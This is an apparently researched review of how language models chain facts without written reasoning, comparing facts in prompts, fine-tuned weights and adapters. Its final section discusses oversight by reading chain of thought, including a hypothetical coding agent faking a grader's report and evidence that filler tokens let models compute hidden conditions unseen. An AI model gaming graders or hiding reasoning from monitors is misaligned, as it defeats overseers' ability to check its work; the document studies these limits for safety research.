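One of these uses a path-star graph, in which several separate paths of equal length lead from a central point. The model gets the end point of one path and has to write out that path from the centre. The first step is the hard one, because the centre has one neighbour on each path. To choose the right neighbour, the model has to trace the path back from its end to the centre before it writes anything.

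Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, put a new graph in every prompt. When the graph had d paths, their models chose the right one about 1/d of the time, no better than guessing. The failure doesn't depend on the size of the graph. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models*, notes that two versions of GPT-2 and a differently designed model, Mamba, all failed even with two short paths.

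In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained networks to store one fixed graph in their weights, with each connection learned as a separate pair of points. They also trained the networks to write out 75% of the paths and tested them on the rest. On graphs with up to 50,000 points and paths of 6 to 10 hops, transformers trained from scratch were perfect or far above chance on paths that had never appeared whole in training. This was true even when the researchers trained them on only the first step of each path, so that the later steps could not help.

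#### Why the path-star result reverses

The failure with the graph in the prompt comes from how the models were trained. While a model learns to write a path, it sees the correct path up to the current point. After the first step, it can find each next point by looking up the current one in the prompt. Only the first step requires tracing the path back, and the model has to learn that step without help from the others. Bachmann and Nagarajan confirmed that this shortcut caused the failure, and a transformer can learn the task when training requires it to predict several tokens at once.

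The success from the weights has a different explanation. In the usual picture, a network stores connections in something like a lookup table:

score of v after u = e_u · W e_v

Here e_u and e_v are the vectors for points u and v, and W is a matrix that stores which pairs go together. The score is high only for points that appeared together in training. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that their networks arranged the vectors themselves so that points on the same path were close together. In its simplest form, this gives

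score of v after u = e_u · e_v

Suppose a network learns about Russ and Hay, and about Hay and Showing, in this way. Training on the first pair moves Russ's vector towards Hay's, and training on the second moves Hay's towards Showing's. Russ and Showing end up close together although no training example mentions both. On the path-star graph, the network then only has to pick the neighbour of the centre whose vector is closest to the end point's, which replaces ten lookups with a single comparison. Networks that couldn't adjust these vectors failed at the task, which supports this explanation.

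The arrangement appeared even when the networks trained only on single connections. This is surprising because a lookup table would fit the same data and is easier to learn. The researchers don't have a full explanation.

Balesni and colleagues found no such effect for Russ and Showing. One possible reason is that Noroozizadeh and colleagues had to train on each connection in both directions on large graphs, whereas Llama learned the connection in one direction, naming Hay when asked about Russ. Noroozizadeh and colleagues also gave their network extra blank tokens, which allow more computation before an answer.

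Closeness would only partly help with ordinary two-hop questions. Suppose Hay was born in Showing and works in another city. Both cities are two steps from Russ, so the network still has to use the words "born in" to choose between them. The path-star graph has only one kind of connection, so this choice does not arise. Noroozizadeh and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings extend to natural language, and warn against applying conclusions about graphs in the prompt to graphs in the weights.

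An ordering is another structure that a network can store compactly. A network that gives each object a position on a line can compare any two without going through the ones between them. In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained networks only on neighbouring pairs in an ordering, and the networks then compared distant pairs correctly. According to Noroozizadeh and colleagues, the version of the task with the facts in the prompt was difficult even with seven objects.

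#### An early contest between a small network and large models

The best-known reversal is in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024), which compared a small network that had learned its facts in training with two leading models of the time that received the facts in their prompts. Each question was whether one person was older than, younger than or the same age as another.

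The training data compared the people in the test questions only with other people, and gave only the other people's ages. For example, if Ada is older than Cy, who is 50, and Bo is younger than Di, who is 40, then Ada must be older than Bo. To work this out from a list of facts, a model has to find Cy and Di among all the people that the facts connect to Ada and Bo.

The full list had about 28,000 facts on average. GPT-4-Turbo couldn't take that many, so the researchers gave it a selection of about 5,400 that was enough to answer the question. They tested Gemini 1.5 Pro on both the full list and the selection.

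| Model and source of facts | Direct answer | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, selected facts in the prompt | 33.3% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, all facts in the prompt | 28.7% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, selected facts in the prompt | 37.3% | 12.0% |
| Small network, facts in the weights | 99.3% | not tested |

Guessing would score 33.3%. Gemini did worse with written reasoning mainly because it often concluded that the facts didn't settle the question, which counted as wrong.

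The reasoning that the small network did during training explains much of this result. Over that very long training, it worked out most of the missing ages from the comparisons, although nobody had trained it to do so. At the test, it only had to look up two ages and compare them.

Comparing two ages is also easier for a network than chaining two facts, because neither lookup depends on the other and the network can do both in the same layers. In a simpler version of the task, the network correctly compared people whose ages it had seen only as single facts. The same kind of network never succeeded on two-hop chains built from such facts, as Zhang and colleagues also found. The historical questions of Yu and colleagues also require comparing dates, so they too differ from the question about Russ, where the second lookup can't start until the first has found Hay.

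The comparison shows little about present-day models, since both large models are long out of date. The small network was trained only on this one artificial world. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports that networks trained for this long may apply what they have learned to new facts less well than researchers had expected.

#### How much the reversals prove

These results conflict with the simplest reading of the prompt control, that c is the same in both places. If it were, accuracy from the weights could never exceed accuracy from the prompt, because r can't be greater than 1. But accuracy was 99.3% from the weights and 37.3% from the prompt, which would require an r of about 2.7.

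But in each of these tasks, the networks being compared are different or were trained differently. The formula assumes a single network that does the same thing in both conditions, so the reversals don't refute it for two-hop questions. They do show that neither the prompt nor the weights is always the easier source. Training can organize facts in the weights to save later steps if the facts have a structure, such as a path or an ordering. Two unrelated facts about Russ and Hay have much less structure of this kind.

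### Controls for a fair comparison

A fair comparison would change only where the facts are. Four things need to stay the same.

If one condition uses real entity names and the other uses invented ones, the model can guess from associations only in the condition with real names. Using invented names in both conditions avoids this, but the model then has to learn some of the facts by fine-tuning, which may also change how well it reads a prompt. An experimenter could split the triplets in half and fine-tune two copies of a model, one on each half. Each copy would answer questions about its own half from the weights and about the other half from the prompt, so both conditions would include every triplet and both copies.

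Differences in wording between the prompts can change the result of the comparison. In the first comparison in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026), adding the relevant facts to the prompt seemed to make answers to three-hop and four-hop questions worse. But the prompt with the facts also told the model to use only the facts provided, and the prompt without them did not. When both prompts included this instruction, the facts helped at one, two and three hops, and the apparent harm at four hops disappeared.

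However, giving the model the same instruction with and without the facts isn't always fair. A model told to use only the facts provided has hardly any way to answer when it receives none, and in that study it scored close to zero even on one-hop questions. The instruction in a comparison of prompt and memory should ask for a direct answer and not mention where the facts come from.

Normally, only the prompt condition shows the model the possible answers. To control for this, the experimenter can print the same list of candidate cities in both conditions or score only the probabilities of those cities. Printing the list is the better control because it also shows the model the names in both conditions.

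**The number of competing facts.** *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) reports that placing irrelevant documents between the two that a question needs makes the answers worse, and that documents on a similar topic do more harm than random ones. The prompt score therefore depends on both the number of distractors and their similarity to the relevant facts. In Balesni and colleagues' experiment, the prompt contained 22 facts, while fine-tuning had put 1,386 into the weights. Gemini 1.5 Pro could take about 28,000 short facts in 2024, so all 1,386 would fit in a prompt today. Testing the prompt condition with 22 facts, then a few hundred, then all 1,386 would show how much of the prompt's advantage comes from having fewer facts to choose from. The match can't be exact, because the weights would still contain everything from pretraining.

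## Which hop fails when the two facts come from different sources

The experiments with Russ and Hay put both facts in the prompt or both in the weights, so they can show that the model failed but not at which hop. Putting one fact in the prompt and leaving the other in the weights can help locate the failure. For example, the prompt could state that Russ is married to Hay, while the model has to recall Hay's birthplace from its weights.

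A fact can be in the prompt, in the weights from pretraining, or in the weights from later training, so two hops give nine combinations. Three of them use the same source twice, and their results are already familiar. The other six mix sources, and the three views lead to different predictions about them.

On the storage view, fine-tuning stores a new fact as a word to output. The fact should therefore fail as the first hop, where later layers need an entity, but work as the second hop, where the word is the answer. The practice view, in the strict form that the small networks of Zhang and colleagues suggest, predicts the opposite, that a network can use a fact it has seen only on its own as the first hop but not as the second.

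The sceptical view is an objection to the comparison, so only a strong form of it yields a prediction. The strong form is that models chain facts in a prompt by matching names, and that this routine can't connect to facts in the weights. If so, any chain that combines a fact from the prompt with one from the weights should fail, whether the fact in the weights is old or new.

| First hop → second hop | Storage view | Practice view | Sceptical view, strong form |
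|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt → pretrained | Works | Works | Fails |
| Pretrained → prompt | Works | Works | Fails |
| New → pretrained | Fails | Works | No prediction |
| Pretrained → new | Works | Fails | No prediction |
| New → prompt | Fails | Works | Fails |
| Prompt → new | Works | Fails | Fails |

The practice view's prediction in the last row is the least certain. The prompt names Hay, so the lower layers could look up Hay's birthplace at the position of the name, as they would for a single-hop question, and attention could carry the result to the end of the prompt.

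### A new first hop with a pretrained second hop

Balesni and colleagues tested this combination in the experiment where Llama 3 scored about 20%. They made 17 sets of about 20 invented facts that link fictional people to real things. In one set, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They fine-tuned Llama 3 on one set at a time and then asked questions such as "Consider the favorite programming language of Nadia Hassan-Virtanen. What is its release year?" Scala's release year had to come from pretraining. There were 63 types of question in all.

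Llama answered more than 99% of the first-hop questions correctly, about 65% of the second-hop questions, and about 20% of the two-hop questions without written reasoning. Llama saw only one wording of each fact and went through the data 20 times, whereas it had seen 30 wordings of Russ's marriage in a single pass. Preliminary tests suggested that neither these differences nor the learning rate explained why Llama did better here than with two invented facts.

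Llama lacked about a third of the second facts, which lowered its score. It had both facts for roughly 0.99 × 0.65 = 64% of the questions. If all its correct answers came from chaining, it chained 0.20 / 0.64 = 31% of the pairs it had, a compositionality gap of 69%.

But some of the correct answers were probably guesses. Llama could produce only tokens from valid answers, which makes guessing easier when a question has few possible answers. Names can also give hints. In another set, the fact to learn is a person's country of birth, such as Finland for Hassan-Virtanen, and Virtanen is a common Finnish surname. Balesni and colleagues argue that no shortcut could produce a score above chance in this experiment, but their baseline of shuffled answers doesn't account for such hints.

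Shi reran the benchmark with 18 sets and 1,380 questions, and also tested the models before fine-tuning. Llama got 8% right when it had not yet learned anything about these people. If g is the chance of a lucky answer and q is the share of questions that the model answers by chaining, then

accuracy = q + (1 − q) × g

and so q = (accuracy − g) / (1 − g). Dividing q by the share of questions for which the model knows both facts gives its success rate on pairs it knows. The last column below is calculated in this way and is not in either paper. The first row borrows Shi's 8% for g, which may be too low for the scoring that Balesni and colleagues used.

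| Experiment | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Second-hop accuracy | Chained, of the pairs known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balesni and colleagues, Llama 3 | (8%) | 20% | 65% | 20% |
| Shi, Llama 3 | 8% | 17% | 67% | 15% |
| Shi, Qwen2.5 | 9% | 11% | 66% | 3% |

So Llama can use a new fact as a first hop, but it does so less than 31% of the time. Qwen2.5's two-point gain could be due to chance. With LEGIBLE, which trains the network to represent the bridge as an entity, Llama's score on the same questions rose to 49%. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from how ordinary fine-tuning stores the first fact, as the storage view predicts.

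Some of the remaining failures may involve second facts that the model can recall but not use. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) calls such facts inert. It reports that a fact's linear readability in the model before fine-tuning predicts whether the fact supports further inferences afterward better than recall does. However, those inferences were statistical generalizations, not two-hop questions.

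### New facts in either position

Balesni and colleagues tested new facts only as first hops. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) tested them as both first and second hops in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, mainly with the open model OLMo-7B. In one dataset, the model learns that John Doe lives in Tokyo and then must name the language people speak in his city. In the other, it learns that the mayor of Tokyo is John Doe and then must name the mayor of the city where the Sensoji temple is. In both cases, Tokyo is the bridge and the model knows the other fact from pretraining.

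The researchers ranked the correct answer among all the answers in the test set by the probability the model gave each one. The correct answer's average rank improved in both datasets during fine-tuning on the single facts. For the second dataset, this is better evidence than Shi's 81 to 89% on questions that ended in a newly taught word, because all the candidate answers were names the model had just learned. It couldn't do well just by favouring new names over old ones.

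An average rank doesn't show how often the correct answer came first, so the result can't be compared directly with Llama's 20%. The effect also appeared only at some learning rates.

#### Where the network stores the fact

To see how OLMo used the new facts, Feng and colleagues looked for parts of the network in three roles. Informative parts store the new fact, upstream parts turn the question into a state that can retrieve it, and downstream parts turn the retrieved fact into the answer. For each part C, they defined scores based on R, which measures how well the model answers (for example, the log-probability of the correct answer):

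informative score = R(original model with C's fine-tuned weights) − R(original model)

downstream score = R(original model with C's output computed from the fine-tuned model's input to C) − R(original model)

The downstream score is high if C, with its old weights, does something useful with the new information that reaches it. An upstream part gets a high score if disabling it does more harm with the later layers' new weights than with their old ones. The researchers used linear approximations of all three scores to save computation.

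When the new fact was the first hop, the informative components were feed-forward blocks in the early and middle layers, at the person's name. Late layers then retrieved the language at the end of the question. When the new fact was the second hop, late feed-forward blocks at the end of the question held it, downstream of the early and middle layers at the temple's name.

It therefore matters which layers fine-tuning changes. Training only early layers let OLMo use the new fact as a first hop but not as a second hop, and training only late layers had the opposite effect. Ordinary fine-tuning stored the fact in both early and late layers.

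This result also helps rule out the simpler explanation that training a model to produce "Tokyo" after "John Doe" might make related words such as "Japanese" more probable without a second lookup. If that were enough, training only the late layers, which are closest to the output, should have worked for the first hop as well.

*Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) covers only single-hop questions, but its results are consistent with this account. It copied selected weights from a fine-tuned model into the original and found that a model can retrieve a fine-tuned fact either while processing the entity's name or at the last token before the answer. Either route alone was sometimes enough, but in other cases the model needed both.

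The result makes the failure with Russ harder to explain. Balesni and colleagues had trained Llama's lower layers on the marriages and higher layers on the birthplaces, the arrangement that worked for OLMo when it had one new fact at a time. One remaining difference is that OLMo's training data had mentioned its bridge, Tokyo, in many contexts before fine-tuning, while Llama had been trained on only two facts about its bridge, Hay, both of them new.

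#### Learning to use a fact

Feng and colleagues also propose that a network acquires the upstream and downstream parts during pretraining, when it trains on an implication of a fact it has already learned. For example, a model that has learned where someone lives can better predict a sentence about the language spoken in that person's city by learning to use that fact. If it trains on the sentence before it has learned the fact, it can only memorize the sentence.

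This predicts that the order of the training data matters. When the researchers continued pretraining OLMo, it failed to learn this kind of inference if all the implications came before the facts. They report the same effect in versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2 with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They could also transfer a newly learned structure by adding and subtracting sets of weights, so that a model predicted counterfactual implications.

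These findings support the practice view, though not its strict form, in models much larger than the ones Zhang and colleagues trained. OLMo could use the name of Tokyo's new mayor at the end of a chain even though fine-tuning had presented that fact only on its own. Practice with Tokyo as a bridge, or with questions about mayors, may have been enough. The name Hay, by contrast, had never referred to this person in pretraining, so the model had no practice using it as a bridge.

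### Facts in an adapter

In *Knowledge Interaction in Hypernetwork-Based Continual Learning*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested all six mixed combinations in one model, Qwen3-8B. They put the new facts in an adapter rather than teaching them by ordinary fine-tuning. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a network's behaviour while its original weights stay fixed.

In LoRA, a common type of adapter, a weight matrix W becomes

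W + BA

where B and A are two narrow matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 8, in which B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, needs only 65,536. Experimenters usually train an adapter on examples, as Shi did. Zheng and colleagues instead used a hypernetwork, which is a network that produces weights for another network. Theirs, called SHINE, reads a text and generates an adapter from it without any further training.

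The pretrained facts were real ones that Qwen3 could recall, and the new facts used invented names. Each combination had 800 questions. With only one chain of facts, a model may not need to compose anything. If the question asks for a curator and the prompt names only one, the model can give that name. The researchers therefore made a second version with two chains built from the same relations, and asked about each chain in turn. For this version, the table shows the average score over both questions.

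| First hop → second hop | Answered with the bridge, one chain | Correct, one chain | Correct, two chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained → prompt | 5.75% | 80.12% | 81% |
| Prompt → pretrained | 0.00% | 83.00% | 63% |
| Pretrained → adapter | 95.00% | 3.12% | 1% |
| Adapter → pretrained | 97.00% | 0.25% | 1% |
| Prompt → adapter | 5.88% | 55.25% | 15% |
| Adapter → prompt | 1.00% | 96.38% | 2% |

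These scores measure latent composition only if Qwen3 couldn't write out its reasoning. Zheng and colleagues prompted it to reply with only the target entity, and the replies printed in the paper are nearly all bare names. But Qwen3 also has a mode in which it reasons before replying, and they don't mention whether they switched it off. It was probably off, because a model that had reasoned at length would be unlikely to give the bridge as its answer 95% of the time. If it was on, the high scores in the first two rows would be much weaker evidence of latent composition.

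#### The prompt and pretrained knowledge

Qwen3 combined a fact from the prompt with a pretrained fact in either order. When there were two chains, it rarely gave the answer from the wrong chain, doing so about 5% of the time when the pretrained fact came first and less than 1% when it came second. If its reasoning mode was off, this contradicts the strong form of the sceptical view. A model can recall a bridge entity from its weights and find it in the prompt, or take a bridge entity from the prompt and recall a fact about it.

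Adding the second chain lowered accuracy from 83% to 63% when the prompt supplied the first hop, but made no difference when the weights supplied it. The second chain may have made it harder for the model to pick out the right bridge from the prompt.

#### Failures with the adapter

The results with the adapter look like a general failure to compose new facts, but each combination has a different problem.

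When the adapter supplied the first hop and pretraining the second, Qwen3 usually answered with the bridge entity. Asked for the capital of the country that an invented register was about, it answered "Morocco" instead of "Rabat". This is the error that the storage view would predict. But with two chains, it named the right bridge in 48% of cases and the other chain's bridge in 46%. Apparently, the adapter had linked the relation to both countries without linking each register to its own country, so the failure was in storing the first fact, not in composing it with the second.

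When the pretrained fact came first, the bridge was usually right even with two chains (88%), so the failure came at the second hop. This seems to favour the practice view, but the direction of the questions could also explain it. In both examples that the paper prints for this combination, the question reverses the fact in the adapter. In one, the adapter's text gives Havana as the sole focus of the Pruthglyth Dossier, and the question is which record is about the capital of Cuba, so the model has to get from Havana to the dossier.

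Berglund and colleagues showed that models can easily reverse a fact given in the prompt but failed to reverse one learned through ordinary fine-tuning. If adapters from a hypernetwork have the same limitation, Qwen3 would have failed most of these questions even if they had named Havana. The 3.12% is therefore weak evidence about composition.

In the printed examples, at least, the 55.25% result with the first hop in the prompt involved facts in the forward direction. With two chains, Qwen3 gave the right answer 15% of the time and the other chain's answer 4% of the time, so it evidently followed the chain in some cases. But 69% of its replies matched no name in either chain, and some of these may have been garbled versions of the right name. One printed reply is "Pilmbre" where the answer was "Praelm Zhilmbreov". A model that followed the chain but couldn't reproduce an unfamiliar name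 from the adapter would also fail this test.

The drop from 96% to 2% when the adapter supplied the first fact and the prompt the second is the hardest to interpret. The 96% probably came from copying the only suitable name in the prompt. But with two chains, picking one of the two names at random would have scored about 50%. The paper's table puts 88% of the replies in the category that matches neither chain, while its text says that most replies named the bridge. One of these must be wrong, so the result is weak evidence.

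Checking the single facts would have helped in all four cases. Zheng and colleagues confirmed that Qwen3 could recall the real facts but don't report checking the facts in the adapter. A separate test suggests that the adapter influences single-hop answers. When the prompt, the adapter and pretraining each supplied a different answer, Qwen3 gave the prompt's answer 57% of the time, the adapter's 27% and pretraining's 9%. But those questions used real subjects and mostly real answers, which are probably easier to store than invented names.

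Chains with one fact from each of the three sources had similar problems. Scores ranged from 22 to 68% with a single chain, but with two chains the answers hardly depended on which chain the question was about.

### Which predictions survive

The evidence counts most against the strong form of the sceptical view, because a model could combine a fact from the prompt with one from pretraining, whichever came first. That evidence comes from one model with 8 billion parameters. The more modest sceptical view is still right that success with two facts from the prompt doesn't show how well a model can chain two facts from its weights.

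The storage view correctly predicts that a new first hop causes trouble, although it doesn't cause complete failure. The strict practice view predicts that a new second hop will fail, which conflicts with the results from OLMo. Those results are consistent with a looser version, in which the network needs practice with the bridge entity but not with every fact about it.

The looser version also suggests why two new facts about Russ and Hay fail when one new fact can work in either position, since the bridge was new as well as the facts. To separate the effect of new facts from that of a new bridge, an experimenter could use Tokyo, a familiar bridge, teaching a model that Russ lives in Tokyo and that Tokyo's mayor is John Doe, and then asking for the mayor of Russ's city. The MQuAKE cases in which both hops are new come close to this test, but the answer is a word that the model has just learned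 to output.

Nobody seems to have cleanly tested whether a model can combine a fact from the prompt with one learned through ordinary fine-tuning. The only results for this combination come from the hypernetwork, where it isn't clear that the adapter stored the facts properly. The Llama that Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned would be a good model to test, since it answered every single-hop question correctly. The prompt could state Russ's marriage among ten others and leave Hay's birthplace to the weights. A failure would mean that Llama has trouble using the stored birthplace even when Hay's name is in the prompt.

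A second test would put the birthplaces in the prompt and keep the marriages only in the weights. Llama would then have to recall Hay and find that name in the prompt. If it failed only this test, the problem would be with the stored marriage. If it passed both tests and still scored 0% with both facts in the weights, it could use each stored fact on its own but could not use a recalled entity to look up a second fact in the weights.

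## What the comparison supports about unwritten reasoning in the strongest models

The experiments that took one fact from the prompt and one from the weights mostly used models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, whose weights anyone can download and retrain. The models that people most want to oversee are much larger, and many of their developers keep the weights private, so outsiders can usually only ask them questions. Most tests of these models therefore use real facts from pretraining, and don't include a version with the same facts in the prompt.

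### Real facts, answered from memory

In January 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tested how well leading models chain facts from memory without writing out their reasoning. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions correctly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 31% and 7%.

A third hop adds another fact the model might fail to retrieve, but this alone doesn't explain the drop. If a model retrieved each fact independently with probability p and always combined the facts it retrieved, it should score p² at two hops and p³ at three.

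| Model | Two hops | p | Three hops, predicted | Three hops, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 77% | 46% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 56% | 17% | 7% |

Both models did worse than predicted. Perhaps facts are harder to retrieve late in a chain, or combining them sometimes fails too. The three-hop questions may also have used more obscure facts.

Any test with real facts must also account for memorized answers. Balesni and colleagues cite later work by Yang and colleagues (2025), which found that memorization could explain most, though not all, of models' correct direct answers to two-hop questions.

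One way to avoid memorized answers is to write questions so odd that nobody is likely to have asked them before. In September 2026, one tester used such questions on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A typical question was which element's atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after. Other versions described Belgrade in increasingly roundabout ways.

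| How the question identified Belgrade | Astra | Sol | Runs per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| As the national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The same, with Ulm as Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% | 20 |

The full test had 24 prompts, and Astra did at least as well as Sol on all of them. The tester told both models to give the answer as their first token, and OpenAI's interface reported zero reasoning tokens for all 540 answers from each model. The tester had made up many of the questions, and so no longer strongly suspected that Astra had trained on them.

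The tester says the study was less systematic than existing benchmarks and used unrealistic questions. It covered only two models, without error bars, and the tester chose the examples above as especially instructive. Each percentage comes from asking the same question many times, so it measures how reliably a model answers that question, not how many such questions it can answer.

The tester also concedes that Astra may sometimes have skipped steps. All four questions in the table have the same answer, and few airports are named after inventors, so a model could ignore the river and guess the best-known one. But if Astra had relied entirely on that shortcut, its accuracy shouldn't have fallen to 20% when the question mentioned Einstein instead of Ulm.

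Missing knowledge probably explains little of that last drop, since a model as capable as Astra almost certainly has Einstein's birthplace stored in its weights. The model may have failed to retrieve Ulm in such a long question, or retrieved it too late to complete the remaining steps.

### Recall or composition

Greenblatt's scores are ambiguous in the same way, because accuracy is again r × c, the chance of retrieving the facts times the chance of combining them. Gemini's two-hop score is almost twice that of Opus, and a difference in either r or c alone would explain this equally well. If both models combined facts correctly 95% of the time, r would have to be 33% for Opus and 63% for Gemini. If both retrieved the facts 65% of the time, c would have to be 48% for Opus and 92% for Gemini.

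Checking that a model knows every single fact wouldn't settle this, because it may still fail to retrieve one inside the longer question.

There is some indirect evidence that Astra's improvement goes beyond recall. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) reports that Astra, run on 37 benchmarks without CoT, performed much better than earlier models on tasks that need serial reasoning. These include the ARC-AGI puzzles, where the model must work out a rule from examples in the prompt, and Sally-Anne questions about what a character in a story believes. Such tasks need little stored knowledge about the world, so better recall is an unlikely explanation for the gains. Astra's system prompt differed from the one used for the earlier models and helped it answer without reasoning, though the testers doubt that this affects the comparison.

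Astra solved 92% of the problems in the first ARC-AGI set but only 31% of the sudokus and 24% of the crossword clues. It also scored 100% on a task called n-hop lookup, at up to ten hops. The post doesn't describe this task, so it isn't clear whether the facts were in the prompt or had to be recalled from the weights. If they were in the prompt, the score would be far better than anything Detkov and colleagues saw in open models.

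#### Using the same stored facts twice

Astra's design may also explain its gains on stored facts. Fortune (2026) reported that part of Astra is a looped transformer, in which the hidden states pass through some layers more than once. The person who tested Astra on the Belgrade questions suggests that looping gives the model several chances to retrieve facts stored in its early layers.

This fits the results of Zhang and colleagues, in which a looped network no deeper than the ordinary one could reuse facts learned for the first lookup in the second. Looping could therefore improve composition from the weights without adding facts or depth to the model. But those networks were tiny, and nobody outside OpenAI can check which of Astra's layers repeat or what they store. OpenAI reportedly attributes the improvement to greater intelligence, not to recurrence. A test with all the facts in the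 prompt would help distinguish these explanations, because a gain that comes only from reaching stored facts twice should be much smaller in that test.

### A matched version of the Belgrade question

The shortest Belgrade question needs two facts, with a count in between. The model has to find the inventor, count the letters in the surname, and find the element with that number. An experimenter could move each fact into the prompt separately:

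| Version | Whose name the airport bears | Which element has that number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | From memory | From memory |
| 2 | In the prompt | In the prompt |
| 3 | In the prompt | From memory |
| 4 | From memory | In the prompt |

Version 1 is the original question. In version 2, the prompt would list invented cities, each with an airport named after an invented inventor, and a table of invented elements with their numbers. The lists need enough entries that a random guess would rarely be right, and the inventors' surnames should vary in length. Version 3 would combine the invented cities with the real elements. Version 4 would ask about Belgrade but use the invented elements.

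The experimenter should test each single fact separately, and should also ask for the number of letters on its own. A model may recall the length of a famous surname but have to work out the length of an invented one, which would make versions 2 and 3 harder for a reason unrelated to chaining. All four versions should include the same instruction not to write out any reasoning, along with a list of possible answers. A few hundred questions of the same form would be much more informative than one question repeated hundreds of times.

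Sol got 30% on version 1. If it also got about 30% on version 2, the problem would probably be the counting or the length of the chain, because it would fail even without having to remember anything. If it did well on versions 2 and 3 but badly on version 4, the problem would be the stored fact about the airport. If it did badly only on version 1, it could use either stored fact alone but couldn't get from one to the other.

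Running the same set on Astra would show where it improved. A gain on all four versions would point to better chaining in general, while a gain on version 1 alone would mean Astra had become better at connecting stored facts. That result still wouldn't fully separate retrieving a fact from using it, since a bridge entity can be present in a form that later layers can't use. To separate the two, researchers would have to patch Astra's hidden states, and only OpenAI can do that.

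Detkov and colleagues already compared large open models with both facts in the prompt and with both in the weights. This experiment would mainly extend their design to closed models and add the two mixed versions, in which one fact is in the prompt and the other is in the weights.

### How far each result reaches

If a model reliably answers a new two-hop question from memory, with guessing and shortcuts excluded, its success shows that latent composition of stored facts is possible. Failure is weaker evidence, because the model might still succeed under other conditions.

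The 0% on Russ and Hay therefore supports only the claim that, after ordinary fine-tuning on two separate facts about an invented bridge entity, the models Balesni and colleagues tested couldn't combine them without CoT. It doesn't show that language models can't reason latently, since the same Llama sometimes chained a new fact with a pretrained one. That conclusion is even less plausible for newer models, given the Belgrade questions and Greenblatt's 60% for Gemini, though neither test can fully rule out shortcuts.

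A high score with the facts in the prompt shows only that a model can follow a chain through text it has just received. The open models that never missed a two-hop question when the facts were in the prompt still got at least a third of them wrong from memory. Finding out whether a model can silently connect two facts it learned in training therefore requires testing that directly.

Trivia scores are also weak evidence of how much silent thinking a model can do in general. One common measure is the no-CoT time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes 50% of the time without written reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute used competition mathematics to estimate horizons of 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the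 problems in training, which would inflate its figure.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives 15 to 40 minutes as the most likely range on a broader set of tasks, but that estimate depends heavily on an assumption. Astra did so well on the existing short-answer tasks that the fitted horizon was 2.5 hours. The testers then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that take people 2 to 96 hours, and assumed Astra would score zero on them, which lowered the fitted horizon to about 19 minutes.

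A mathematics problem gives its details in the prompt, but the methods for solving it come from the weights, so a half-hour horizon on such problems doesn't show how many stored facts Astra can chain. On the Belgrade questions, Astra usually failed at a chain that, according to the tester, would take a person who knew the facts less than two minutes.

### Oversight by reading the chain of thought

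Some researchers hope that a model planning something harmful would have to write down enough of its plan for a human or another model to notice. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, give the main argument for this. A transformer has a limited number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of steps in a row before it produces a token. Any reasoning that needs more steps must pass through the written text. They call the length of the longest computation possible without an interpretable intermediate step the opaque serial depth.

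*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more specific rule for what counts as an interpretable step. The output has to be a human-readable kind the model learned to produce in pretraining, such as text or code, and later changes to the model must not turn it into an encoding of hidden states. The rule is fairly permissive, since it allows all the usual kinds of later training, including reinforcement learning. By this measure, the depth of open models mostly follows their number of layers and has grown slowly. The paper also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

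This limit applies whether the facts are in the prompt or in the weights, but it is only an upper bound. Zhang and colleagues' looped network could compose facts that an ordinary network of the same depth couldn't. If Astra is at most twice as deep as GPT-4, we can infer little from its depth alone about how many more stored facts it can chain. Sheffield and colleagues describe their measure as an imperfect proxy and want developers to report it alongside direct tests.

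Weak composition from the weights offers less reassurance than Balesni and colleagues suggested in the first version of their paper. As they point out in their revision, a model that is looking for a flaw in its training, or working out how an evaluation operates in order to pass it dishonestly, may have most of the relevant facts in its prompt, or may store them more prominently than trivia. For example, a coding agent might read one file showing that the grader checks only whether a certain report exists, and another showing that the agent can write to the report's folder. To see that it could fake the report, the agent must combine two facts from the prompt. Models are good at that, so a poor score on questions about Russ's spouse gives almost no assurance about the agent.

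Models can also silently use tokens that mean nothing to a reader. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 leading models on multiplication, nested arithmetic and counting variables in code. The prompt contained everything specific to the problem. When they inserted filler before the answer, such as a fixed list of animals or numbers, many of the models improved, by up to 13 percentage points. With filler, Claude Opus 4.5 could also satisfy a hidden arithmetic condition without getting worse at its main task.

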